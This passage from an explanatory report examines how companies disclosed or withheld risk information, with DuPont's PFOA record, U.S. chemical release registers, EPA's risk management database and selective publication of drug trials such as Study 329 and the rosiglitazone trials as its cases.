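| 2000–01 | 3M announced that it would give up its Scotchgard chemical, which persisted in the environment and entered people's blood | A West Virginia water utility told customers about C8 and passed on DuPont's assurance that its guidelines were safe. In 2001 a lawyer took evidence to EPA |

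A company can dismiss a worrying result without falsifying any data, as DuPont did with the liver tests. In 1978, DuPont's physician, Y.L. Power, wrote that the frequency of borderline results disturbed him, though he did not consider them clinically significant and thought 31 people too few for a valid conclusion. He also reported that high liver enzymes were nearly four times as common among employees who worked near Teflon as among a control group. DuPont had the tests evaluated again at two laboratories. Their results were correlated, but the laboratories defined "normal" differently. DuPont adopted the more permissive definition and reported internally that there was "no conclusive evidence" of a health problem caused by work.

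In 1981, after 3M's finding in rats, DuPont looked at eight pregnancies among exposed workers. One baby had eye defects and a single nostril, and another had defects of the eye and tear duct. A third had PFAS in its umbilical cord blood. EWG, an environmental campaign group, counts two affected babies among seven. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA Says DuPont Withheld Chemical's Danger* reports that DuPont moved women out of the PFOA areas and told them to consult a doctor before becoming pregnant. The company presented the move as a precaution and did not tell the women about the two babies with defects.

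DuPont told employees in written answers, "We know of no evidence of birth defects caused by C-8 at DuPont," and said it would investigate further. That April, a member of its epidemiology staff wrote a 19-page proposal to study pregnancies at the plant, according to an exhibit list from EPA (2016). Two cases of birth defects among eight pregnancies could not prove that C8 was the cause, so DuPont could defend its statement as literally true. But an employee deciding whether to have a child would surely have wanted to know about those two cases.

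Gaber and colleagues write that the companies knew of the danger by 1970, forty years before the public health community. That figure measures the time between the companies learning that large doses were toxic to animals and outside scientists establishing disease in people, which they did only from 2011. The delay was shorter for animal toxicity alone, because published studies in the 1980s reported liver damage, and one group warned that PFOA "may represent a severe health risk". 3M had also made some of its knowledge public, as its own medical director had published the discovery of fluorochemicals in workers' blood. However, the review *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time* reports that 3M researchers had already found PFOA and the related chemical PFOS in fish during the 1970s, and it faults both companies for doing little to follow up such findings.

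### The duty to report substantial risks

DuPont had no general duty to send its 1961 rat study to a federal agency. That changed in 1977, when the Toxic Substances Control Act came into force. Under Section 8(e), a company that makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical must tell EPA immediately if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment, unless it knows that EPA is already adequately informed. EPA's guidance on interpreting this duty, which the agency acknowledges is not binding, allows 30 calendar days.

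The weakness of this rule is that the company first judges whether a risk is substantial. If it decides that a result does not show a substantial risk, EPA may never learn that there was a decision to question. The agency began its case against DuPont only after a lawyer for local residents brought it the evidence.

EPA alleged that DuPont's failures to report ran from June 1981 to March 2001. It could seek up to $25,000 for each day of a violation before 30 January 1997 and up to $27,500 for each day after that. The maximum penalty for a single violation lasting the whole period would have been about $184 million.

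In December 2005 the company settled eight counts, seven of them under section 8(e), by agreeing to pay a $10.25 million fine and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. EPA (2005) described the fine as the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained. Most of the project money was for research into whether nine DuPont products could break down into PFOA, so the settlement paid for some new safety knowledge. The rest was for safer chemistry teaching in local schools.

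Gaber and colleagues put the combined sum at less than 2 percent of the $1 billion a year in revenue that DuPont attributed to PFOA. If only 10 percent of that revenue was profit, a margin chosen purely for illustration, DuPont would have earned back the fine in a little over five weeks. At almost any plausible margin, the fine was small compared with what the company earned from PFOA over those two decades.

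The Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data* reported that DuPont admitted no liability. A spokesperson had earlier argued that the case was "not about the safety of our products" but about "administrative reporting". *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005) reported that the company also said it had interpreted the reporting rules differently from EPA. The settlement did not resolve that disagreement. DuPont's defence has some merit for the 1981 blood samples, because PFOA in a baby's blood proves exposure but not injury. It is harder to accept for the two babies with defects, or for drinking water that exceeded the company's own guideline.

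### The C8 Science Panel

Residents learned much more from a private lawsuit. A local family had sold farmland to DuPont in 1984, and the company dumped waste from PFAS production on it. The family blamed the waste for illness and for the deaths of almost 300 cattle. They settled confidentially with DuPont in 2001, but by then Bilott had the documents. Thirteen residents soon brought a class action over contaminated drinking water.

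In November 2004, DuPont agreed to a settlement worth $107 million, which included equipment to filter the water of six districts (Frisbee, Brooks and colleagues, 2009, *The C8 Health Project*). The two sides also agreed to set up a panel of three epidemiologists to determine whether PFOA had a "probable link" to any human disease. They jointly chose Kyle Steenland of Emory University, David Savitz of Brown University and Tony Fletcher of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (Vermont Department of Health).

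Anyone who had used the contaminated water for at least a year could take part in a health survey. Participants received $150 for completing a questionnaire and another $250 for giving blood, and 69,030 people enrolled in 2005 and 2006. Their average PFOA level was about six times the national figure. Checks showed that the main laboratory's early results were about 30 percent too high, so the project retested some 25,000 samples. *Predictors of PFOA Levels in a Community Surrounding a Chemical Plant* reports that the share of eligible people who joined is unknown. People who already felt ill may have been more likely to enrol.

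The panel estimated people's past exposure from the plant's releases, wind patterns, river and groundwater flow, and old addresses, rather than relying on a single blood test per person. It then compared disease rates at different levels of exposure and checked reported cancers against medical records. Under the settlement, a "probable link" meant that PFOA and a disease were more likely than not connected among the residents. Scientists usually require stronger evidence before they call something a cause.

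By the end of 2012 the C8 Science Panel had found probable links to six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol and high blood pressure in pregnancy. Its *Probable Link Evaluation of Cancer* (2012) shows that the strength of the evidence varied even between the two cancers. In Little Hocking, Ohio, the most contaminated district, testicular cancer was 5.9 times as common as in unexposed areas, but that estimate was based on eight cases and had a plausible range of 2.2 to 15.7. For kidney cancer, some analyses found that risk rose with exposure and others did not.

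*Pregnancy-Induced Hypertension “Probably Linked” to PFOA Contamination* (Holtcamp, 2012) reported that the panel's first probable link, between PFOA and high blood pressure in pregnancy, obliged DuPont to pay up to $235 million to monitor residents' health. Personal injury claims by more than 3,500 people, based on the panel's findings, later cost $670.7 million, about 65 times EPA's fine.

### Why the lawsuit produced more knowledge than the reporting duty

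Section 8(e) requires companies to hand over information they already have, but not to conduct studies. Even if DuPont had complied fully, residents would not have learned which diseases to watch for, because the company's workforce was too small to show this. A study of deaths among Washington Works employees included 12 from kidney cancer and one from testicular cancer, whereas the panel's main cancer study followed 32,254 people and confirmed 113 cases of kidney cancer and 19 of testicular cancer.

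The lawsuit also gave DuPont's opponents access to its files and a financial reason to read them. After the settlement, DuPont paid for research it did not control. Both sides had agreed on the scientists and the standard of proof before anyone knew the results, which made it harder for either to dismiss an unwelcome answer. Residents had a reason to complete the survey, because that was how they received their share of the settlement.

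This was a slow and narrow way to learn about a hazard. The panel reported on cancer in 2012, more than 25 years after DuPont first detected PFOA in public water, and it studied one chemical out of thousands. Its work also depended on a farming family finding a lawyer willing to sue DuPont. Prompt reports in the 1980s could not have replaced the panel's research, but they might have led EPA to order research, or residents to filter their water, much earlier.

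### Judging the companies without hindsight

Later research may overturn some of the panel's conclusions. In *The evolution of PFAS epidemiology*, Boston, Keck and colleagues (2025) argue that later studies do not support a causal link between PFOA and either kidney cancer or thyroid disease. The reviewers work for Roux, an environmental consulting firm. The panel's former members themselves wrote in 2020 that the evidence on thyroid disease had "gotten weaker".

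Their argument about kidney cancer is less convincing, because they tend to treat results that narrowly miss statistical significance as evidence of no effect. One analysis that combined several studies put the risk at 1.23 times normal, with a plausible range of 0.99 to 1.51, which is compatible with no effect but also with a substantial one. The World Health Organization's cancer agency now classifies PFOA as carcinogenic to humans, although it considers the human evidence on kidney cancer limited.

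DuPont cannot fairly be said to have known in 1981 what the panel concluded in 2012. The signs that worried its staff most, abnormal liver tests and birth defects, did not correspond to any of the six linked conditions, and the panel found no probable link to liver disease. Rat studies pointed to testicular cancer, but also to liver and pancreatic cancers, for which the panel found no link in people. Official views of a safe level have also changed greatly. In 2016 EPA advised a limit of 70 parts per trillion for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water. In 2022 its interim advice for PFOA was 0.004 parts per trillion, more than 17,000 times lower.

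A fairer test is whether the companies disclosed what they knew at the time, including the uncertainties. By 1991, DuPont knew that PFOA was toxic to animals, stayed in human blood for years and had reached its neighbours' tap water at levels above the company's own limit. In 2000, with a lawsuit approaching, one of DuPont's lawyers wrote that the plant now recognised that it "must get public first", and added "better late than never".

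### Settlements and rules up to late 2026

Boone (2026) notes in *3M agrees to pay more than $7 billion to settle 'forever chemical'* that the EPA has set strict limits on PFAS in drinking water. Most of the money, however, has come from lawsuits. 3M had already agreed to pay public water systems more than $10 billion. On 3 November 2026, it announced a further settlement of up to $7.35 billion with people who say contaminated groundwater made them ill. Up to 120,000 people could share it over nine years, an average of about $61,000 each. 3M admitted no liability and can withdraw if too few people accept.

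In August 2026 a federal judge approved more than $2.5 billion in settlements that New Jersey reached with 3M, DuPont and two DuPont spinoffs, Chemours and Corteva, according to Reuters' *New Jersey's $2.5 billion 'forever chemicals' settlements with DuPont, 3M, others win* (2026). Chemours has also reached a $450 million settlement with the federal government. Law360's *DOJ's $450M PFAS Deal Win For Chemours* calls it a major win for the company because the sum is so small.

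Gaber and colleagues recommend that PFAS settlements require the companies to release their internal documents. Researchers could then check whether the 39 papers from Bilott's cases are typical, and whether the companies sponsored favourable research on the same scale as tobacco firms.

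## Public registers of chemical releases

A public register leaves less to a company's judgement than the reporting rule in the DuPont case, because every plant above a certain size reports the same facts on the same form each year.

The main American register was created after the Bhopal disaster. On the night of 2 December 1984, about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical used to make pesticides, escaped from the Union Carbide plant there and killed thousands of people. Union Carbide also made methyl isocyanate at Institute, West Virginia, where a leak of another pesticide ingredient sent more than 100 people to hospital the following August. In much of the United States, people living beside such a plant had no right to know what it stored. Concern about Bhopal led Congress to pass the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in 1986, as AIHA's *EPA Revises Hazardous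 Chemical Inventory Reporting Regulations* (2026) recounts.

Under the Act, local emergency planning committees prepare for chemical accidents, and plants must notify the authorities immediately of a serious leak. Plants also send their local committee, the state and the fire department a yearly list of the hazardous chemicals they store. The best-known part of the Act, the Toxics Release Inventory, covers the chemicals that leave the plant, including routine pollution.

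### What the inventory contains

A plant has to report if it belongs to a listed industry, has the equivalent of at least ten full-time employees and handles more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical in a year. For most chemicals the threshold is 25,000 pounds if the plant makes or processes the chemical, and 10,000 pounds if it uses it in another way, such as to clean machinery. Thresholds are much lower for some substances that persist in the environment, including mercury (10 pounds) and PFAS (100 pounds). The inventory began with about 300 chemicals and covered only manufacturers. It now lists about 800 and also covers mines and many power stations.

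By 1 July each year, the plant reports how many pounds of each chemical it released into the air, water and land during the previous calendar year, and how much it sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal. EPA puts the figures online, where anyone can look up a single plant. The law does not require companies to take new measurements, so many of the figures are estimates.

The solvent maker from the earlier example might have to report that 30,000 pounds of vapour escaped from its plant last year. But the form has no place for the rat study, and if the solvent is not on EPA's list, the company does not have to report anything.

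### Share prices and reported releases

EPA published the first figures in June 1989. In *Pollution as News* (1995), the economist James Hamilton tested whether investors learned anything new from them. He compared companies' share prices on the day of publication with the prices expected from general market movements. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day. Newspapers were also more likely to write about companies with higher figures.

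Well-informed investors would have had about as many pleasant surprises as unpleasant ones. An average loss suggests that investors had underestimated how much companies polluted, or how much regulation and lawsuits over the pollution would cost those companies. But the estimate depends heavily on a single day, when other news could have affected the same industries.

Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the 40 companies whose share prices fell most when their chemical releases were made public later cut their emissions by more than others in their industries. If the fall in share prices caused the cuts, publication reduced pollution without any new legal limit. However, companies whose first figures were unusually bad might have improved anyway, since a more ordinary year often follows a bad one.

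In EPA's totals, reported releases of the chemicals listed from the start fell by almost half in about a decade, which seems to show a much bigger effect. But Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and EPA ran a voluntary programme to reduce emissions of 17 of the listed chemicals. The disclosure law applied to manufacturers across the country at the same time, so researchers have no similar group of unaffected plants for comparison.

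Some of the fall was probably not real. The thresholds depend on how much of a chemical a plant handles, not on how much it releases. Suppose a plant processes 26,000 pounds of a chemical and releases 2,000. The next year it processes 24,500 and releases 1,900. Its releases fell by only 5 percent, but it no longer has to report, so 2,000 pounds disappear from the national total. In *What Do We Really Know?* (2008), Lori Bennear estimated that plants dropping below the thresholds could account for up to 40 percent of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts, which leaves room for a substantial real decline.

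Even an accurate total in pounds does not measure risk. A pound of dioxin is far more dangerous than a pound of methanol, and fumes from a remote chimney harm fewer people than the same fumes from a vent beside a school. A plant that replaces 10,000 pounds of a mild solvent with 1,000 pounds of a potent carcinogen cuts its total by 90 percent but may put its neighbours in more danger. EPA has a model that weights releases by toxicity and likely exposure, but its scores are harder to explain to residents than pounds are.

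### Mine-safety records in financial reports

A change in the rules for American mines provided a better test because it affected only some owners. The US mine safety agency already published each mine's violations and injuries on its website. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, which mainly reformed financial regulation, also required mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, to include their safety violations in those reports and announce the most serious safety orders within four business days.

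Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, compared mines whose owners filed with the SEC with mines whose owners did not, before and after safety disclosure in financial reports became mandatory. Safety citations fell by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent relative to the other mines. Labour productivity also fell, by about 0.9 percent, perhaps because miners spent more time on precautions.

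Almost all the information that the new rule required companies to disclose was already public. Christensen and colleagues think the rule worked by making more people aware of the records. An investor who would never search the mine agency's website might notice a list of violations in an annual report, and so might the executives who had to sign it.

Under-reporting by mine owners probably does not explain the whole result, because government inspectors issue the citations. A bigger concern is that the law passed a few months after an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia in April 2010. The mine's owner was a listed company, and the disaster may have made other listed companies more careful even without the new rule. Still, the study is stronger evidence than the fall in reported chemical releases because it has a comparison group.

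### Secret chemical names

A register is much less useful if companies can leave out the names of the chemicals. The Toxic Substances Control Act, the main US law on industrial chemicals, long made that easy. Before 2016, a company introducing a new chemical could claim that the chemical's identity was confidential, often without giving reasons, and the claim had no expiry date. By 2010, EPA was keeping secret the identities of about 17,000 of the 84,000 chemicals on its national list. The law gave health studies less confidentiality, but EPA often published them with the chemical's name removed, so a reader could learn that a substance caused liver tumours in rats but not which substance it was.

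Since Congress reformed the Act in 2016, companies have had to justify most confidentiality claims when they make them. EPA must review every claim to hide the identity of a chemical already on the market, and at least a quarter of most other claims. Protection usually ends after ten years unless the company justifies it again, so the first claims made under the new law reached that limit in June 2026. Doctors and emergency responders can obtain confidential information when they need it. *An Environmental FOIA* points out that companies still do not have to justify secrecy for manufacturing processes or for a chemical's uses.

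Oil and gas companies have more freedom to keep the ingredients of fracking fluid secret, because their disclosures fall mostly under state law. Fracking means injecting water, sand and chemicals into rock to release oil or gas. A company that claims an ingredient as a trade secret on FracFocus, the industry's disclosure website, typically gives its concentration but leaves out its name and identification number. Few states require the company to justify the claim with facts. Some states, including North Dakota and New Mexico, require disclosure only after drilling, so neighbours cannot use the information to test their water beforehand.

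In 2016, FracFocus tried to ease companies' fear that rivals would copy their products by letting them list the products separately from the chemicals, so that rivals could not tell which chemicals were in which product. A 2020 University of Chicago study cited in *An Environmental FOIA* found that companies still withheld ingredients at high rates. This suggests that copying was not their only concern, though some may have feared that rivals could work out the formulas anyway.

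A study of more than 170,000 wells in 20 states, summarised by its author for Bocconi University, found that listed companies responded to public pressure by using fewer toxic chemicals and making fewer trade secret claims. Privately owned companies instead made more claims to hide toxic ingredients, especially when they expected stricter regulation.

After Donald Trump's election in 2016 made stricter rules less likely, private companies disclosed more of the toxic chemicals they used. If their trade-secret claims had protected only valuable formulas, the election should have made little difference. But FracFocus also introduced a new form that year, which could account for some of the change. The study is also a reason for caution in applying the mine results to other companies, since firms without outside shareholders may respond to publicity by hiding more.

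### The database of high-risk plants

Nearly 12,000 American plants hold enough of an extremely hazardous substance, such as chlorine or ammonia, that the Clean Air Act requires them to file a risk management plan with the EPA. The plan covers the plant's chemicals, past accidents and emergency arrangements, and estimates how far a worst-case release could spread.

A 1999 law restricts access to the worst-case estimates. People can read them on paper in federal reading rooms, for up to ten plants a year and any others that could affect the area where they live or work. Congress did not restrict the rest of the plan, but for years anybody who wanted to see it also had to visit a reading room, ask state or local officials, or file a freedom of information request. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) describes how the agency has repeatedly changed its mind about making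 access easier:

| Date | What EPA did |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Required plants to give hazard information within 45 days to anyone who asked |
| 2019 | Repealed that duty because of the risk of terrorism |
| 2024 | Restored it for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles, and put most of the plans' unrestricted contents in an online database |
| April 2025 | Took the database offline |
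| February 2026 | Proposed to restore the database without its map and end plants' duty to answer requests |

In January 2025, a group of trade associations including the American Chemistry Council asked EPA's new administrator, Lee Zeldin, to shut down the database. They objected that anyone with an internet connection could look up the chemicals and safety procedures at thousands of plants. More than 90 percent of these chemicals were also on a Department of Homeland Security list of substances that attackers might misuse. A Justice Department assessment from 2000 supports part of their argument, finding that facts that are harmless when scattered can help an attacker choose a target once they are collected in one place. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, similarly told EPA that too much transparency could undermine national security.

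The Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters (2025), which represents unions and environmental groups, replied that the database held nothing sensitive. It listed a plant's location, chemicals and accident history, gave only yes-or-no answers about its emergency plans, and left out the worst-case estimates. The coalition argued that replacing dangerous chemicals or redesigning plants would protect people better than hiding the information.

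EPA's own evidence offers little support for the security argument. The agency wrote in its proposal that it knew of no new data linking publication to crime or deliberate releases. It cited a study that found 84 deliberate incidents at chemical and petrochemical plants, but no terrorist attack since the 1970s on North American process industries, excluding pipelines and transport. Accidents are common by comparison. Between 2014 and 2023, 757 plants had at least one accident serious enough to report under the programme. According to Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, companies have reported 113 deaths from such accidents since 2004, and more than 760,000 people have had to evacuate or take shelter.

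The database was online for only about 13 months, so the absence of attacks does not prove that it was safe. Before that, the information was available but hard to collect. The Toxics Release Inventory is a more useful precedent because it has made plants' locations and chemicals public for decades, and EPA says this has not increased security risks. However, the inventory does not include the same emergency information as the database.

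Chernila and Pacenza (2026), in *Proposed Rule Doesn’t Consider the Latest Research, Threats to Communities*, written for the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, argue that if a release would be catastrophic enough to attract terrorists, neighbours need to know about it. But a serious hazard gives both attackers and neighbours more reason to want the information, so this argument does not settle how much to publish. Their argument about cost is stronger. EPA estimates that the 2024 duty to share information costs $12.8 million a year, which Chernila and Pacenza calculate is about $1,112 per plant. The database itself adds no reporting work, because plants already file the plans.

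Chernila and Pacenza also point to an explosion at Valero's refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, in March 2026, when the refinery's plan was no longer on EPA's website. They do not show that anybody was hurt because the plan was missing, and emergency services may have had other access to it. Their comment links to a copy in their organisation's online archive. An attacker with time to search could find that copy, but a resident looking for information during a fire might not know it existed.

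Companies have also used security claims to avoid criticism. In 2008 an explosion killed two people at the plant in Institute, West Virginia, which Bayer CropScience then owned. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, cancelled a public meeting after Bayer claimed the discussion could reveal sensitive security information. The rules Bayer cited did not appear to bind the board, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Secrecy Shuts Down Briefing on 2008 Chem Accident*. The board held its meeting in April 2009. That month Bayer's American chief executive, William Buckner, admitted to Congress that the company had sought secrecy partly to prevent a public debate about methyl isocyanate, the chemical that had escaped at Bhopal.

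EPA's proposal gives the trade associations only part of what they wanted. The restored database would show each plant's chemicals, safety data sheets, accident history and emergency contacts, but people could search it only by county or plant name. Someone living near a county line would have to know to search the neighbouring county too. EPA suggests that residents who want more can ask their local emergency planning committee, but in a 2023 survey about a third of those committees were inactive or of unknown status. The agency also asked for comments on removing the database permanently, while acknowledging that this could leave communities and emergency responders without critical information.

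The database was still offline when the comment period closed on 11 May 2026. EPA had published no final rule by early December, and its page *Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule*, last updated in August, still described the changes as a proposal. J. J. Keller's *EPA releases 2026 regulatory agenda* lists a final rule for January 2027, but under a separate review of the programme, so the date may not apply to the database.

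## Unpublished drug trials

A drug company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must register every trial it means to rely on with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), state in advance how it will analyse the data, and submit the results even if the trial fails. For many years no law required it to share those results with doctors. Researchers can therefore compare the results the FDA received with those available to doctors, and calculate how much selective disclosure changed a drug's apparent value.

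### Antidepressants in the FDA's files and in the journals

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared FDA records with journal publications for 12 antidepressants that the agency approved between 1987 and 2004. The FDA's files contained 74 trials with 12,564 adult patients. The researchers searched the journals for each trial and wrote to the manufacturers about the ones they could not find.

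The FDA counted a trial as positive if the drug clearly beat a placebo (a dummy pill) on the main measure the company had chosen beforehand. Turner and colleagues used "questionable" for trials that the FDA considered neither positive nor clearly negative, for instance because the drug failed on the main measure but did well on several secondary ones.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
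|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, 48 of which (94 percent) appeared successful. The FDA counted 38 successes among 74 trials (51 percent).

Missing trials explain only about half of that gap. If the journals had described all 51 published trials as the FDA did, 37 (73 percent) would have been positive. The rest of the gap comes from 11 articles that presented an unsuccessful trial as a success. They highlighted a favourable result on a measure other than the planned one, and nine left out the result on the planned measure. Switching measures can easily make a useless drug look good. If such a drug has a 5 percent chance of passing on each of ten independent measures, it has a 40 percent chance of passing on at least one.

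Turner and colleagues also calculated how much better patients did on the drugs than on placebo. They divided the difference between the two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The average effect was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, or 32 percent larger.

The same two causes account for the inflation. According to the FDA's data, the published trials had an average effect of 0.37 and the unpublished ones 0.15. Weighting each group by its number of patients gives

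(9,115 × 0.37 + 3,449 × 0.15) / 12,564 ≈ 0.31

Without the unpublished trials, the average rises to 0.37. The missing trials therefore contributed about 0.06 of the inflation, and the way the articles reported the remaining trials contributed about 0.04. The researchers used a more elaborate weighting, but the simple one gives the same total. If the standard deviation on a depression scale is 8 points, a figure chosen for illustration, a reader of the journals would expect the drug to beat placebo by 3.3 points instead of 2.5. Doctors weigh that benefit against the side effects, so the exaggeration may have led them to prescribe the drug to some patients for whom the true benefit was too small to justify the risk.

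Each of the 12 drugs still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues combined all its trials. *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs*, a later review of 522 published and unpublished trials, found the same for all 21 drugs, though most of the effects were modest. The figures also don't prove that the companies hid the missing trials. Journals may have rejected some of them, since editors also prefer positive results. The tendency for successful studies to be published more often than unsuccessful ones is called publication bias.

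A follow-up study found that reporting had improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had judged 15 of the trials positive, and journals had published all 15. Of the other 15, seven (47 percent) were published with their unfavourable result stated plainly, compared with 11 percent for the older drugs. The inflation of the average effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and disappeared when the researchers counted only doses the FDA had unambiguously approved.

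Four drugs are a small sample, so a few publication decisions can change the result. Five of the six unpublished trials were of one drug, vilazodone. For the two newest drugs, the researchers found no hidden or misreported trials. New disclosure rules took effect between the two groups of drugs, but antidepressants in particular also faced lawsuits and bad publicity in that period, so the rules may not fully explain the improvement.

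### Study 329

Turner and colleagues measured how much published articles exaggerated benefits. The article on Study 329 is the best-known example of one that also understated harm. Between 1994 and 1998, 12 North American centres in the trial gave 275 adolescents with major depression eight weeks of paroxetine, an older antidepressant called imipramine, or placebo. SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), paid for the trial and sold paroxetine as Paxil.

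A confidential company memo, later leaked to the press, recommended managing the release of unfavourable adolescent data to "minimize any potential negative commercial impact". A 2001 psychiatric journal article on Study 329 called paroxetine "generally well tolerated and effective" (Doshi, *The BMJ*, 2015). McHenry and Jureidini, who studied documents from lawsuits, argue that a ghostwriter drafted the article and that the company controlled its message. The article's named authors have denied the ghostwriting charge.

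Independent researchers eventually obtained the trial data. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, reported that depression scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo, differences that chance could easily explain. Patients on paroxetine had more suicidal thoughts and behaviour. For 34 percent of participants, the team had the original case report forms, which record what happened to each patient. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, the team concluded from these forms that the first analysis had put some suicidal events under milder labels such as "mood lability". Readers could not have discovered this from the 2001 article.

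Classifying such events takes judgement, and two members of the team had worked for people suing over the drug, one as an expert witness and the other as a paid analyst for a law firm. But the team let anybody check its work by posting the study reports, data tables and computer code, which the original article had not provided.

### New York's lawsuit and GSK's register

New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GSK for fraud in June 2004. The suit alleged that the company had conducted at least five studies of Paxil in children and adolescents but released only one, Fox News reported. According to California Healthline's *New York Attorney General Files Suit Against GlaxoSmithKline for Alleged Concealment*, no earlier lawsuit had claimed that suppressing negative trial results was illegal.

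American Medical News (2004) reported that GSK called the accusations "unfounded" and said it settled to avoid the cost of defending itself. Reed Smith's *Food and Drug Journal* (2005), a law firm's newsletter that took the industry's side, reasonably pointed out that GSK had given the FDA the results of all its paediatric trials and had presented the available negative ones at medical conventions. DuPont, by contrast, settled charges that it had kept its findings from the regulator.

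The FDA had never approved Paxil for patients under 18, but American doctors may prescribe an approved drug to other groups of patients, and many prescribed Paxil to teenagers. These doctors needed the trial results at least as much as the FDA did, but few would have attended the convention session where the results were presented.

GSK paid $2.5 million, less than five hours of the drug's worldwide sales in 2003, and admitted no wrongdoing. The more important part of the settlement was a public register of trial results. GSK had announced the register two weeks after Spitzer sued, and the New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* made it binding. The company had to post a summary of every trial it sponsored that finished after 27 December 2000, along with older trials that mattered to doctors' decisions about drugs it was promoting. New results were due within ten months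 of a trial's completion for drugs already on sale, and within ten months of launch for new drugs.

The agreement also required GSK's chief legal officer to certify compliance every year for ten years, and it let the attorney general request full reports and raw data at random. It allowed delays for patent applications and journal publication, and it let GSK decide which outside researchers could see full reports and data. Even so, Pink Sheet's *Paxil Settlement Requires Disclosure Of Early Phase Research* reported that the agreement went further than the American drug industry's trade association had been willing to go. British prosecutors investigated whether GSK had been slow to tell the British regulator about the risks to under-18s, but they brought no charges because the law at the time was too weak.

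In 2012 GSK agreed to plead guilty to misbranding Paxil, as part of a $3 billion settlement that also covered other drugs. The U.S. Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations* alleges that the company helped prepare a misleading journal article and did not make available two other trials in which Paxil failed to help young patients.

The journal has still not retracted the article. It added a notice of concern only in September 2025, after a lawyer sued its owner and publisher, and by then other papers had cited the article 451 times (Retraction Watch, *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher*, 2025). A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026, ruling that a journal article is not a consumer good. The journal's review was still open then (Retraction Watch, *Judge tosses lawsuit over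 controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*, 2026).

### Rosiglitazone

GSK's register let outsiders study the company's drugs without asking its permission. *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression* (Sugarman, Loree and colleagues, 2014) used the register to analyse a complete set of the company's paroxetine trials. The register's most famous use concerned rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that GSK sold as Avandia.

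*Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death from Cardiovascular Causes* (Nissen and Wolski, 2007) combined 42 trials, many of them unpublished, and estimated that rosiglitazone raised the odds of a heart attack by 43 percent. Most of the trials were too small to show such an effect alone, and they were designed mainly to study blood sugar.

The estimate was fragile because it rested on only 86 heart attacks among patients on rosiglitazone and 72 in the comparison groups. The plausible range ran from a 3 percent to a 98 percent increase, and a few more or fewer heart attacks could have made the result statistically insignificant. Nissen and Wolski had only summaries for most trials, so they could not check whether each reported heart attack was real or when it happened. The absolute increase in risk was also modest. About six in every 1,000 comparison patients had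 a heart attack, so a 43 percent increase would mean two or three more per 1,000.

The FDA soon added a warning about heart attacks to rosiglitazone's label. In September 2010 it restricted the drug largely to patients whom other medicines did not help, and the European Medicines Agency recommended suspending sales. Much of the later argument concerned RECORD, a GSK trial of about 4,400 patients that had found no clear increase in heart attacks. Patients and doctors in RECORD knew who was taking the drug, and an FDA reviewer questioned how the trial's staff had counted heart problems. Researchers at Duke University re-examined the patient records and got results close to the original ones. In November 2013 the FDA announced that it would lift the restrictions.

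RECORD was too small to show that Nissen and Wolski had raised a false alarm. Its original estimate for heart attacks was a 14 percent increase, with a plausible range from a 20 percent decrease to a 63 percent increase, which includes Nissen and Wolski's estimate of a 43 percent increase. Joshua Wallach and colleagues (2020), in *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*, analysed patient-level records that GSK had made available. They estimated a 17 percent increase, again with a range that included no effect. The evidence that rosiglitazone causes heart failure was stronger.

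Summary results were therefore enough to raise a warning but too crude to settle the question. Acting on the warning was still defensible, because most patients could take another diabetes drug while researchers investigated. It would have been harder to justify for a medicine without substitutes.

As part of the 2012 settlement, GSK agreed to plead guilty to leaving safety data on Avandia out of its reports to the FDA between 2001 and 2007. Some of the missing data came from two studies that GSK had begun because European regulators were worried about the drug's effects on the heart. The FDA was missing data as well, and a public register let outsiders investigate without relying on either the company or the agency.

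### Registration and reporting rules

GSK's settlement bound only one company. In 2005, a group of leading medical journal editors introduced a broader remedy by refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered publicly before enrolling patients. Registration shows that a trial exists, so readers can notice if its results are never published. It also records the trial's main measure, so they can see if the researchers later switch to another. The number of registrations rose by 73 percent within five months. But the rule did not require researchers to post results, and journals that claimed to follow it still published many unregistered trials, as Turner and colleagues note in their 2022 follow-up.

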